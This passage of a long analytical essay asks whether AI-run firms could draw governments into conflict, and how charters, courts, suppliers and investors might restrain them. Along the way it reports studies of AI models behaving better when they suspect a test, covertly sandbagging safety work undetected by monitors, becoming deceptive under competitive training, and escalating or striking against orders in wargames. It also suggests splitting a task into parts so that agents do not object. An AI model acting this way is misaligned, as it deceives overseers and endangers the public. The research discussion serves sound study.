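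A model that avoids price-fixing could still do political harm, because most conduct that might draw a government into conflict is legal. American competition law forbids two chipmakers from agreeing on a price but generally allows them to lobby together for a ban on a foreign competitor. Opus 5.5's refusals to collude are therefore weak evidence about whether it would join such a campaign.

### Models that recognise a test

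A model may behave differently when it suspects its business isn't real. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 and repeatedly suspected it was being tested. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also placed small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts.

A model can behave better when its prompt suggests that it is being tested, so tests can understate how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that invited it to cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts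 without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also behave worse than it would with real customers. In one Andon run, Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because the customers were only "part of the simulation anyway".

Anthropic's own audits suggest that the problem is common. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and in 32% of those for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness improved or worsened the models' behaviour.

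### Moloch's bargain

Vending-Bench tests models as their developers release them. A company could train its own model further on whatever brought in sales or votes, which might change the model's conduct more permanently. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied this kind of training in simulations of sales, elections and social media. The title refers to Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice and now a metaphor for competition in which everyone gives up something they value to win.

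| What the models competed for | Gain in success | Increase in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Attention on social media | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The misconduct percentages are relative increases, so their importance depends on each model's starting rate. If 2 in 100 posts had contained disinformation before, a 188.6% rise would bring that to nearly 6 in 100.

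El and Zou's experiment is the clearest evidence here that training can produce misconduct nobody asked for. The models became more deceptive even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful. An owner who ordered honesty but rewarded only results could therefore end up with a dishonest company.

These figures have no known independent replication. Persuasion experiments by Hackenburg's team partly support them. In those conversations with real people, selecting the most persuasive replies also slightly raised the share of false claims. But a simulated electorate may be easier to fool than a trade ministry with its own experts.

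### Models that play states

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. A turn worked as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move.
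2. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different.
3. Both actions took effect at once. They came from a list of 30, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. Occasionally, the simulation replaced an action with a more violent one to represent an accident. Only the player affected knew that it was an accident.

In 329 turns, no model made a concession or withdrew. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that Payne found all three models readily crossed nuclear thresholds, although full strategic nuclear attacks were rare.

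Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. Claude won every open-ended game against another model but only a third of those with a time limit, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning three quarters. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games would use strategic nuclear weapons if it was about to run out of time and lose. An AI manager with an expiring export licence or a loan falling due would also face a deadline, but we can only guess whether it would react the same way.

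The wording of a scenario can also affect how aggressive models are. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about sovereignty over Greenland, played by eight newer and older models from several developers.

All eight models escalated more when the scenario presented the dispute as an opportunity for coercion, and their combined escalation rate rose from 10.7% to 28.6%. In one of the most violent games, the model playing the United States told few detectable lies, so checking only for false statements would have missed the danger.

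Earlier studies found less extreme behaviour on average. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models escalated at first, but peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. In a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. This suggests that a direct prohibition may not be enough for company owners either.

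These figures don't measure a fixed level of aggression. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that rewording a crisis prompt, or even rerunning it unchanged, changes models' decisions. It also cites a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

### Why running a firm is different

In Payne's game, a model playing a president commands missiles and faces an opponent that might strike first. An AI manager has a budget and some contracts, and can bring about a war only through a government that is free to refuse. It is also subject to courts, while the states in the game have no higher authority. If a market becomes too dangerous, a firm can sell its business there and leave, which a country can't do.

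Payne's games also always had a winner and a loser, whereas two companies can often both gain from a deal. So a model that never backs down in a contest for survival may still settle a dispute over chip prices.

A firm has less reason for caution in one respect, because it may be able to leave most of the losses to others. The crisis games don't test how a model behaves when others will bear the losses.

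The games are more directly relevant to governments that ask AI systems for advice. A company could describe a foreign competitor's factories as a chance for its government to gain an advantage by force. If an official passed that description to an AI adviser, the adviser might recommend harsher action, as the models in the Greenland game did when the scenario emphasised coercion. This could happen even if the company said nothing false and the official had no aggressive intent.

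### If an owner orders harmful lobbying

Some evidence suggests that an AI manager would obey an owner who told it to exaggerate a foreign threat so that the government would ban a competitor's products. The model in Nay's lobbying study hid its client's profit motive when told to.

Ethical training might lead a newer model to refuse. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misconduct to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone else is quite different from resisting temptation. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits.

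If such training carries over to politics, the model might openly refuse the owner's request even though nobody had trained it on lobbying. But the owner could pick a model that is less likely to refuse, or retrain one with downloadable weights. The owner could also split the work into harmless-looking parts, so that each agent sees only its own part and may find nothing to object to. One agent might collect facts about the competitor, another select the alarming ones, and a third write the letter.

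A model might also appear to obey and then do the job badly. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The gap was associated with the model's undisclosed ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. GPT-6 Astra never lied in Andon's tests, so its honesty with suppliers there did not guarantee that it would be open with its developer.

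For the owner in the example, this could mean a weak letter to the trade ministry and no explanation. The public might welcome that but couldn't rely on it for protection. A fall from 16% to 10% leaves most of the work intact, and if the same proportions held for lobbying, an owner could make up the loss by ordering 1.6 times as many attempts. Covert resistance could also harm the public, because a model might quietly do a poor job when told to stop lobbying or to report its contacts with officials. If the model refused openly, the owner and anyone auditing the company would at least know there was a disagreement.

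### The missing experiment

No published experiment is known in which AI-run firms could influence a simulated government. Researchers could build one by combining a market like Vending-Bench Arena with a crisis game like Payne's:

1. Several AI-run firms in each of two countries, North and South, compete for chips and customers.
2. Human players act as officials. They can impose export bans, sabotage the other country or go to war, and each measure has a known cost to their own country.
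3. The firms can write to officials, make donations, sell them analysis, or build in a contested area before asking for protection.
4. Researchers repeat the game, changing only the owner's instructions, the firm's share of the losses, or the model that manages it.
5. Human managers with the same AI tools run identical firms for comparison.

The earlier example of a firm that would take 30% of North's spoils from a war could be used to test an AI manager's motives. The firm gains 5.4 if it bears 2% of the losses and nothing if it bears 20%. A manager that presses for war in the first case but not the second is probably responding to profit. If it presses for war in both, the cause must be something else, such as a goal acquired in training or a failure to work out the costs. Researchers could also instruct the manager not to seek hostile measures, to see how far owners can restrain it, or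 instruct it to seek them, to see how readily it obeys.

Researchers would mainly measure how often a firm asks for government action that costs its country more than the firm gains. They could also record how much each firm spends on influence, how many of its statements to officials are false, and whether it tells its owner what it is doing. To measure the damage lobbying itself does, they could compare each country's wealth with its wealth in games where firms can't contact officials.

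The experiment would need many more games than existing experiments have used. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 200 games in each condition to distinguish a firm that seeks harmful measures in 10% of games from one that does so in 20%. Andon's September comparison in the Arena had four. A simulated year of Vending-Bench costs about $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5, so 200 runs for a single firm would cost roughly $21,000 or $95,000, excluding payments to any human players.

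Models might still recognise the game as a test. Researchers could tell them it is a test in some games but not in others, as peralice did, and see whether their conduct changed. Researchers could also study AI managers running real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models come up with real businesses and compete to make the most profit. A model that needed a permit or wanted a local rule changed would have an ordinary reason to contact officials, and researchers could check whether it told them the truth. Researchers would need the officials' consent and would have to keep the stakes low, so this method could show whether a model is usually honest, but not how it would act if it stood to gain a very valuable supply of chips.

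## Would charters, legislatures and courts still restrain an AI-run firm?

States restrained chartered companies mainly by granting charters that expired, keeping the most dangerous decisions about war for themselves, putting company officials on trial, and eventually taking companies over. Modern governments have some version of each power, but they designed most of these powers for companies with human managers. Conflict here means war when discussing chartered companies, and anything from a trade restriction to an armed attack when discussing modern firms.

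### Charters that ran out

When two rival East India companies completed their merger in 1709, the government confirmed the new company's monopoly for at least 18 years. After that it could end the monopoly with three years' notice, but only if it first repaid the £3.2 million it owed the company. Bogart shows that governments used the company's need for renewal mainly to raise money. Queen Anne demanded an interest-free loan of £1.2 million just before the merger. George II took £200,000 and a lower rate of interest on the debt in 1730. In 1744 he took a loan of £1 million, which covered just over a tenth of a wartime deficit. The company got more years of monopoly each time, and its money helped pay for the government's wars.

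The threat of refusal was most serious when others wanted the same trading rights. In 1697 William III needed money for a war with France. The East India Company offered to lend £500,000, but a rival syndicate offered £2 million, at twice the interest, and won the exclusive right to the trade. The old company recovered its position only by merging with its rival. In 1813 manufacturers in northern England pressed for the right to sell to India. An election had just weakened the company's ties to the governing party, and Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India.

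A renewal deadline also gives a company a reason to win political allies. Bogart cites the view that the East India Company deliberately attached itself to the Whig leadership in Parliament to protect its privileges. An AI-run firm would have the same reason to lobby hardest just before each renewal.

Most modern companies exist indefinitely, so they have no charter to renew. A government could create a similar deadline by making a firm renew a licence it needs, and a nearer deadline would deter misconduct more. For example, a firm might earn $1 billion a year from a licensed data centre and discount future profits by 10% a year. Suppose it could gain $3 billion by harming its country, with an even chance that officials would find out and refuse to renew the licence. If the licence has five years left, the profits after that are worth about $6.2 billion today, so the firm would lose $3.1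 billion on average, just enough to deter it. With 20 years left, it would lose only about $0.7 billion on average. A patient AI manager that discounted by 2% a year would expect to lose about $17 billion with the same 20 years left, so renewal might restrain some AI managers better than it restrains people.

All of this assumes officials would refuse. If they needed the data centre so badly that they refused only one time in five, the five-year licence would cost the firm about $0.6 billion on average and deter nothing. Britain was in this position in the late eighteenth century, when it kept renewing the East India Company's monopoly partly because the company was helping to defend India against the French.

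A government could require A-corps to renew the digital certificates they need to act legally. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to obey the law in general, even if none of the AIs running them cares about lawfulness, because paying damages would use up resources they need. They would lose far more without a certificate. But a firm that expected to lose its certificate anyway would have little reason to obey the law in the months beforehand, so the government would need the power to freeze its assets before the certificate ended.

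Governments could restrain a firm more physically by requiring a licence to use large amounts of compute. Barnett suggests that they require new AI chips to verify their location before they will work, and steer small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres instead of owning them. Officials could then tell which sites a firm was using and cut off an unlicensed one. This would shrink a firm but might not stop it. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. An AI manager could therefore keep running on a small rented cluster after its company lost its main data centre.

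### Companies without the power to spend on politics

A legislature can decline to give companies a particular power instead of setting a deadline. Voters in Montana tried this in November 2026, when they approved Initiative 194 by 65% to 34% (Mabie, 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*).

The campaign group behind it, the Transparent Election Initiative, had first proposed an amendment to the state constitution. The state's Supreme Court unanimously rejected that version because it made more than one substantive change, according to KPAX's *Montana Supreme Court rejects initiative on corporate political spending*. The approach was to revoke every power Montana had granted to companies and give back only those they need for business, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025) explained.

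The version that passed is an ordinary law. The ballot text, reproduced in *Dark money ballot initiative receives Montanans' support* (Bolton, 2026), covers "artificial persons", including companies, trusts, charities and trade associations that do business in Montana. They may not contribute to candidate elections, support or oppose parties, or take sides on ballot issues. One that breaks the rule loses all its privileges to do business in the state, but may regain them if it gives up the money involved and certifies that it is complying.

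Supporters argue that this differs from the ban on corporate spending that the Supreme Court struck down in *Citizens United*. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, whose work helped inspire the initiative, told Montana Free Press that no case has required a state to give companies the capacity to spend on politics. Opponents call the law a disguised ban on speech. They can cite the long-standing principle that a government may not make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. Moore accepts that the Supreme Court may have to decide, and that this could take years.

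Montana's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court intervenes. Several groups, including the state Republican Party's central committee, sued on election night, before the Associated Press had called the result. The state's attorney general will not defend the law (Ambarian, 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*), and the initiative's sponsors have asked to defend it themselves (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). Hawaii's legislature passed a similar law in May, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sued in September to overturn it (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights*).

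If courts uphold it, a law like this would work well against AI-run firms. Prosecutors would not have to show what anyone intended, or whether a person or a program chose to spend the money, because the company would lack the legal power to spend it on elections. But the penalty means little to a firm with no business in Montana. A human owner could still take the firm's profits as dividends and donate them personally. The law also covers only elections, so a firm could go on drafting bills and briefing ministers.

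### Permission to fight

The Hudson's Bay Company needed permission to fight a European power, so the Crown kept control of the wars most likely to reach Britain. Parliament tried stricter limits on the East India Company. The India Act of 1784 put the company's political business under a Board of Control that ministers appointed, and declared conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation". The governor-general could no longer start a war without orders from London unless an enemy had attacked, or was preparing to attack, the British or an ally they had promised to defend.

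That exception proved very wide. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, defeated Mysore and took large territories from the Marathas. He could describe each campaign as a response to a threat. He also signed treaties with more Indian rulers, which gave the company more allies to defend. The directors complained about the cost, and London eventually replaced him, but Britain kept most of what he had won.

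Companies can no longer blame slow letters for acting without permission, so a modern government could require a firm to wait for its answer before acting. American law already covers the most extreme cases. It forbids breaking into computers and private military expeditions against countries at peace with the United States, and it requires licences to export weapons and advanced chips. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids citizens to negotiate with foreign governments over their disputes with the United States, but prosecutors have never won a conviction under it, and an AI system is not a citizen. Many acts that could start a quarrel remain legal. The table lists suggested rules for some of them, inferred from the cases of companies that acted before getting permission.

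| What the firm wants to do | Possible rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Start or stop a service that a foreign army uses | Government approval, with officials on call day and night | A hacked network may need shutting down at once |
| Build a large data centre in a place that another state threatens | Approval before construction, and a charge for the risk | The firm may treat approval as a promise of protection |
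| Attack a hacker's computers in return | No approval available to private firms | The firm may call the attack self-defence |
| Bind itself to a threat against a foreign rival | Courts refuse to enforce it, and the firm must report it | The threat may exist only in an AI manager's private instructions |

Wellesley's wars suggest that emergency exceptions should be narrow and short. For example, a firm might be allowed to shut down a hacked service for 24 hours, but then have to restore it unless officials agreed to a longer shutdown. An AI-run firm would be good at finding reasons an exception applied. It could also send officials so many requests that they approved most of them without reading them.

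Approval also makes a government answerable for what the firm does. A government can disown a firm that acts alone, but if its officials approved the act, a foreign government can fairly hold them responsible. Approval should therefore be required only for acts that foreign governments would blame on the home state anyway. Otherwise, the rule will turn ordinary commercial decisions into acts of foreign policy.

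### Somebody to put on trial

Warren Hastings, the first governor-general of Bengal, was the most prominent company official to face trial for his conduct in India. The House of Commons impeached him in 1787 for corruption and for mistreating Indian rulers, and Edmund Burke led the prosecution. The trial before the House of Lords opened in 1788 and lasted seven years, although the Lords sat on fewer than 150 days. In 1795 they acquitted him on every charge, with only 29 of them voting.

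Before Hastings's trial in the Lords began, the Commons rejected the charge most relevant to conflict, that in 1774 he had hired out company troops to an Indian ally for a war against the Rohillas, a neighbouring people. His legal costs nearly ruined him, but the company then gave him a pension of £4,000 a year. The trial showed later governors that they might have to answer in Britain for their conduct, but Wellesley's record suggests that this had limited effect.

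Burke had a defendant but struggled to prove what had happened on another continent years earlier. Investigators of an AI-run firm might have a record of every instruction, message and payment, yet each human involved could truthfully say that someone or something else had made the decision. The owner might have asked only for profit, the director might have approved a summary, and the developer might have trained a model that thousands of companies use.

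American law can hold executives criminally responsible for violations they didn't personally commit. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rats had contaminated food in one of its warehouses. He had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to prevent the problem and failed to do so. A legislature could apply the same principle to AI-run firms by requiring each to name a person who answers for its dealings with governments. But courts have mostly confined the principle to minor offences against public health and safety, and Park's fine was $250. Judges would be more reluctant to imprison someone for a decision that person knew nothing about. A firm might also pay someone with no real control to take the blame, and make up their losses afterwards, as the East India Company compensated Hastings.

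Banks must identify their clients under "know your customer" rules, and Arbel and his co-authors compare this to connecting AI systems to people. They also want the law to act on AI managers directly, by confiscating funds or withdrawing permissions.

Barnett regards proving that every copy of a model has been deleted as an unsolved problem, which makes what might seem the harshest penalty hard to verify. Developers make many copies of a model while training it, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A court could remove an AI manager from a company, much as London recalled governors from India, but it could not rule out that the same model was already running another company.

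### What machine records could show

Unlike Burke, investigators of an AI-run firm could rerun the AI manager's decision hundreds of times, changing only what the firm stood to gain, much as a government might test a supplier's model for bias.

An inquiry could test an AI manager only if the company had kept the model, its instructions and its accumulated memories. Even then, the manager might recognise the test and behave better than it had before. Its written reasoning could help investigators, as models' notes helped Andon Labs distinguish lies from mistakes, but a model might not write down everything that influenced it.

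A firm could also obstruct later investigations by deleting its records after a month. Legislators would have to require firms to keep them for years, and preferably to deposit a sealed copy with someone else, since the AI that made a decision might control the archive. There could be too many records for people to read, so investigators would need AI systems of their own, and it would be unwise to use the model under investigation.

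Machine records could therefore make inquiry much easier than letters from India did, but only under rules that most companies don't yet face. The records would also help most after the event, when a parliamentary committee's discovery of a false report in the log would not end the war it had started.

### Taking the company over

In 1857 many of the East India Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year Parliament transferred the company's territories, revenues and army to the Crown. Thousands of the company's European soldiers objected to the transfer and took their discharge. Shareholders kept receiving a dividend of 10.5% until 1874, paid from Indian revenues. The takeover removed a private company's interest in fighting, but Britain invaded Afghanistan again in 1878 and annexed the rest of Burma in 1886.

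A modern government has many milder options, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed in 2026. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March he determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

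The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California ruled that a parallel designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's action under a different law. The ruling let the government keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised.

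The third judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law did not apply to a contractor that was honest and open about its restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, noting that it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

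A government can evidently drop a large AI supplier without owning any of it. It could drop an AI-run firm even more easily, because the majority's reasoning would apply more strongly to a company whose managers were software that somebody could alter. But a customer can threaten to withdraw only its own business and that of its contractors. The deadline of up to 180 days also suggests that replacing a supplier takes time, even when the government is in a hurry.

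Anthropic was trying to limit the government's use of force and surveillance, and the government punished it for that, so the dispute does not show the state restraining a company that wanted conflict. An AI-run firm that refused to help with an attack could likewise lose its contracts, while one that encouraged the attack might keep them. Independent courts matter because they can restrain the government as well as the firm.

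It would be harder for the government to take over a company outright in the United States than it was in Victorian Britain. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate the owners. At a value of nearly $1 trillion, a company like OpenAI or Anthropic would cost roughly a fifth of what the federal government collects in a year.

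Running the firm afterwards might be simpler in one way. The Crown had to persuade soldiers to accept a new employer, whereas new owners could give an AI manager different instructions. But the state might still be unable to control the firm it owned, because the AI would keep any aims it had acquired in training, and a company with few employees might have nobody else who understood the business.

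### Moving abroad

A firm that disliked any of these rules could look for a government that would not impose them. Argentina has advertised for such companies, although its bill has since become stricter. Investors have done this before. In 1722 the Holy Roman Emperor, who ruled the Austrian Netherlands, chartered a trading company at Ostend that attracted English and Dutch investors shut out by their own countries' monopolies. Britain and the Dutch Republic objected, and the emperor gave up the company in 1731 as part of a deal for British support over the succession to his throne.

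A company can change where it is registered more easily than it can move its customers, chips and power stations. Montana's initiative would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was formed. The government of a large market could likewise require every AI-run firm that sold there to hold a renewable certificate, preserve its records or name a representative. These conditions would do less to stop a firm that had no business in the country it was harming, such as one that sold only to that country's rival.

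A country that leaves a firm alone may also protect it from other governments. If a government demanded records from a firm based in a rival state, the investigation could become a diplomatic dispute. Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might deal with a few states that refused to let others track their AI chips. These measures are forms of conflict, so using them to enforce a check against a lenient state could cause the conflict that the check was supposed to prevent.

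### Could governments lose the ability to refuse?

*The Closing Window* is mainly about whether governments could stop the development of dangerous AI systems, but some of the changes Barnett describes would also weaken their control over companies. He describes 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

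The compute needed for a given AI ability is falling, with estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the slow rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 120 in four years. At the fast rate, it would take about three in two years. A rule that applied only to large data centres would soon fail to cover many of the firms it was written for.

Society's dependence on AI, which Barnett rates as difficult to reverse, threatens all four checks. A government can't credibly threaten to refuse a licence, remove a supplier or break up a firm if doing so would stop hospitals and the army from working.

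Barnett acknowledges that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. That is why he wants governments to act early, but it also makes his warning hard to test. He explains how governments could lose control but does not estimate how likely that is. A business is also easier to restrain than an AI model that has copied itself onto computers around the world, which may need no one's permission to keep running. A firm that wants to sell chips or win contracts needs paying customers, banks to hold its money and courts to enforce its agreements. As long as it needs them, a government can put pressure on it by restricting its access to them.

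Governments may not use that power, however. Barnett points out that a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals. The same fear could make a government reluctant to restrain an AI-run firm that was useful against those rivals. Barnett therefore thinks restraint would need agreements that each side could verify, and cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Inspectors could similarly count the chips in a data centre, but they would find it harder to check what each government had allowed its companies' AI managers to do abroad.

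## Would investors, suppliers, rivals, staff and citizens still restrain an AI-run firm?

People outside government could restrain a chartered company by withholding something it needed, such as money, goods or work. An AI-run firm would still need money and compute, but it might need very few workers, and its government might come to need fewer workers too. Conflict here means war in the historical cases. For modern firms it mostly means hostile acts short of war, except in the fictional scenario at the end.

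### Investors and lenders

The Amsterdam investors who turned against the Dutch West India Company's war for Brazil objected to its cost rather than to cruelty. Phillips and Sharman report that the struggle with the Portuguese cost more than all the company's profits. In 1674 the company raised new capital and rebuilt its business around the Atlantic slave trade.

Investors do not always restrain a company. After the English East India Company won the right to tax Bengal in 1765, its shareholders voted themselves a dividend of 12.5% against the directors' wishes, and Parliament passed a law to limit it. When the company ran short of cash in 1772, the Bank of England would lend only part of what the directors wanted, so they asked the government for help. The next year Parliament lent the company £1.4 million and limited its dividends until it repaid the loan.

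Lenders have more reason than shareholders to oppose risky bets, because they collect the same interest however large the profit is. But a lender's refusal restrains a company only if nobody else provides the money, and a government that relied on an AI-run firm's services would be under pressure to rescue it. Bankruptcy can also take a long time. The Dutch East India Company ran at a loss for decades before it failed.

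Modern shareholders have one reason for restraint that the Amsterdam merchants mostly lacked, because pension and index funds own small stakes in thousands of companies and bear some of the losses when one company profits at the others' expense. In the earlier example, a firm in North gains 5.4 from a war and everyone else there loses 15.4. An investor whose whole fortune is in the firm gains from the war. A fund with 1% of the firm gains 0.054, but if it also owns 1% of North's other companies, and those companies bear more than about 35% of everyone else's losses, the fund loses overall.

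The fund would have to know about the firm's plans and have enough votes to stop them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes with a minority of the shares, so other investors can complain or sell but can't overrule him. Early investors in the Dutch East India Company expected a chance to withdraw their money after ten years, but in 1612 the Dutch parliament let the company keep it. This permanent capital helped the company survive a lost fleet, but it also made it harder for shareholders to restrain the directors.

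An AI-run firm that paid for its data centres out of profits would not need a lender's approval. An AI manager might therefore save cash instead of borrowing, to keep more freedom to act, though this is conjecture. If one person owned the firm, restraint would depend on that person's other interests and conscience. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner who disliked how an AI manager was using the company's assets could take them all as dividends and close the company. Most shareholders have never had that much power, but a passive owner receiving good dividends has little reason to use it.

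### Suppliers

Company-states supplied their own protection, and in the seventeenth century the Dutch East India Company had the most powerful navy between the east coast of Africa and the Americas. But the Hudson's Bay Company relied almost entirely on indigenous suppliers for its furs and prospered more by diplomacy than by war. While the Mughal Empire was strong, the English East India Company also bargained with its emperor, who ruled over 100 million people. As the empire declined in the 1700s, the company relied much more on its armies.

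Most AI-run firms would depend on suppliers more than the East India Companies did, because they would rent both the model that manages them and the computers it runs on. The table shows what different suppliers could do, inferred from how these services work.

| Supplier | What it could do | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that runs the model on its own servers | Refuse certain requests, close the account or replace the model | The firm could switch to another developer |
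| Cloud company | Stop the firm's machines and block access to its data | The firm could keep copies elsewhere, and encryption might hide what it was doing |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Set licence conditions and sue over breaches | It could not switch off a copy the firm had downloaded |
| Chipmaker | Refuse new sales, repairs and software updates | Chips already sold would usually keep working |

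An AI developer or cloud company could cut off an AI-run firm within minutes, much faster than a court could act. The damage would depend on how long the firm took to find a replacement. A firm that earned $1 billion a year and needed a month to switch suppliers would lose about $80 million, but one with a spare model already running might lose almost nothing.

The supplier would also need a reason to act. Suppose it makes $50 million a year from an AI-run customer that it suspects of breaking into a foreign competitor's network. If it closes the account, it loses that income, while most of the benefit goes to other people. But if there were a 5% chance that a court would make it pay for $2 billion of damage, that risk would cost it $100 million on average, and closing the account would be cheaper.

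Arbel and his co-authors expect sellers of compute to prefer registered A-corps, because a seller can enforce a contract with a legal person. But they don't think this preference is enough, because some sellers would want anonymous customers and others would avoid asking questions to escape blame. They propose a public registry where a seller could check an AI's credentials in a fraction of a second, and suggest that a business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the AI caused. The registry could also record which markets an agent may trade in.

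None of this helps if the supplier also wants the conflict. A model developer that would gain from an export ban has no reason to cut off a customer campaigning for one, and it could threaten customers who opposed the ban. If the developer were itself the AI-run firm and owned its data centres, its only outside suppliers would be those selling it inputs such as chips and electricity. A supplier's own actions can also cause trouble, as SpaceX's reportedly did in Ukraine, and an AI-run cloud company could do similar harm to a foreign ministry that used its servers.

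### Rivals

Merchants who traded in a chartered company's territory without permission were called interlopers. They had political allies, and in 1694 the House of Commons resolved that all English subjects had an equal right to trade with the East Indies unless Parliament forbade it. But the East India Company could also win over its opponents. It spent years trying to stop the interloper Thomas Pitt from trading in Bengal, then hired him, and by 1698 he was governing Madras for the company.

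The interlopers who competed with the East India Company wanted a share of its trade, but that did not mean they wanted peace. After the company lost its monopoly of British trade with China in the 1830s, private merchants took over. One of them, the opium trader William Jardine, urged the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, to use force against China, and Britain and China went to war in 1839. Breaking up a monopoly can therefore leave a government facing more firms that want its navy's help.

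Competing AI-run firms would probably oppose one another over rules that favour some of them, as Nvidia and Anthropic do over chip exports. They would probably join forces against rules that restrict them all, such as a law that made every firm wait for official approval before acting abroad. Firms that compete fiercely at home may also agree that the government should shut out a foreign competitor.

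Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect many A-corps to profit from trade and a stable legal order, which would give them a reason to act together against any AI that threatened that order. This is plausible when one firm's misconduct endangers everyone else's business, but less so when the other firms expect to share the gains or can leave the losses to the public.

It is also unclear how firms would behave if the same model managed several. Arbel and his co-authors imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. The copies might accept any flight, or each might insist on its own. Copies of a model running two companies could likewise have identical training but opposing instructions. They might find it easier to predict each other and reach a deal, at the expense of their customers or a third firm. Arbel and his co-authors suggest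 that voters could require developers to train their models in different ways, to prevent too many AIs from sharing goals.

### Staff

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law controls companies by controlling the humans they act through. An employee who might go to prison for carrying out an order has a reason to refuse it. Employees can also resign or tell outsiders what they know, and a company that needs them must take this into account.

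In 1772 William Bolts published a book attacking the East India Company's rule in Bengal, from which it had deported him in 1768. He had grown rich from private trade and had his own grievances, but his book gave members of Parliament an account of Bengal that the directors had not approved. Open refusal was more dangerous. In 1824 Indian soldiers at Barrackpore refused to march to the company's war in Burma, partly because they lacked transport for their belongings. British artillery fired on them, and the war continued.

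Dishonest staff could also be an accidental check on their employer by leaving it too short of money to fight, as happened to the Portuguese Crown in Asia.

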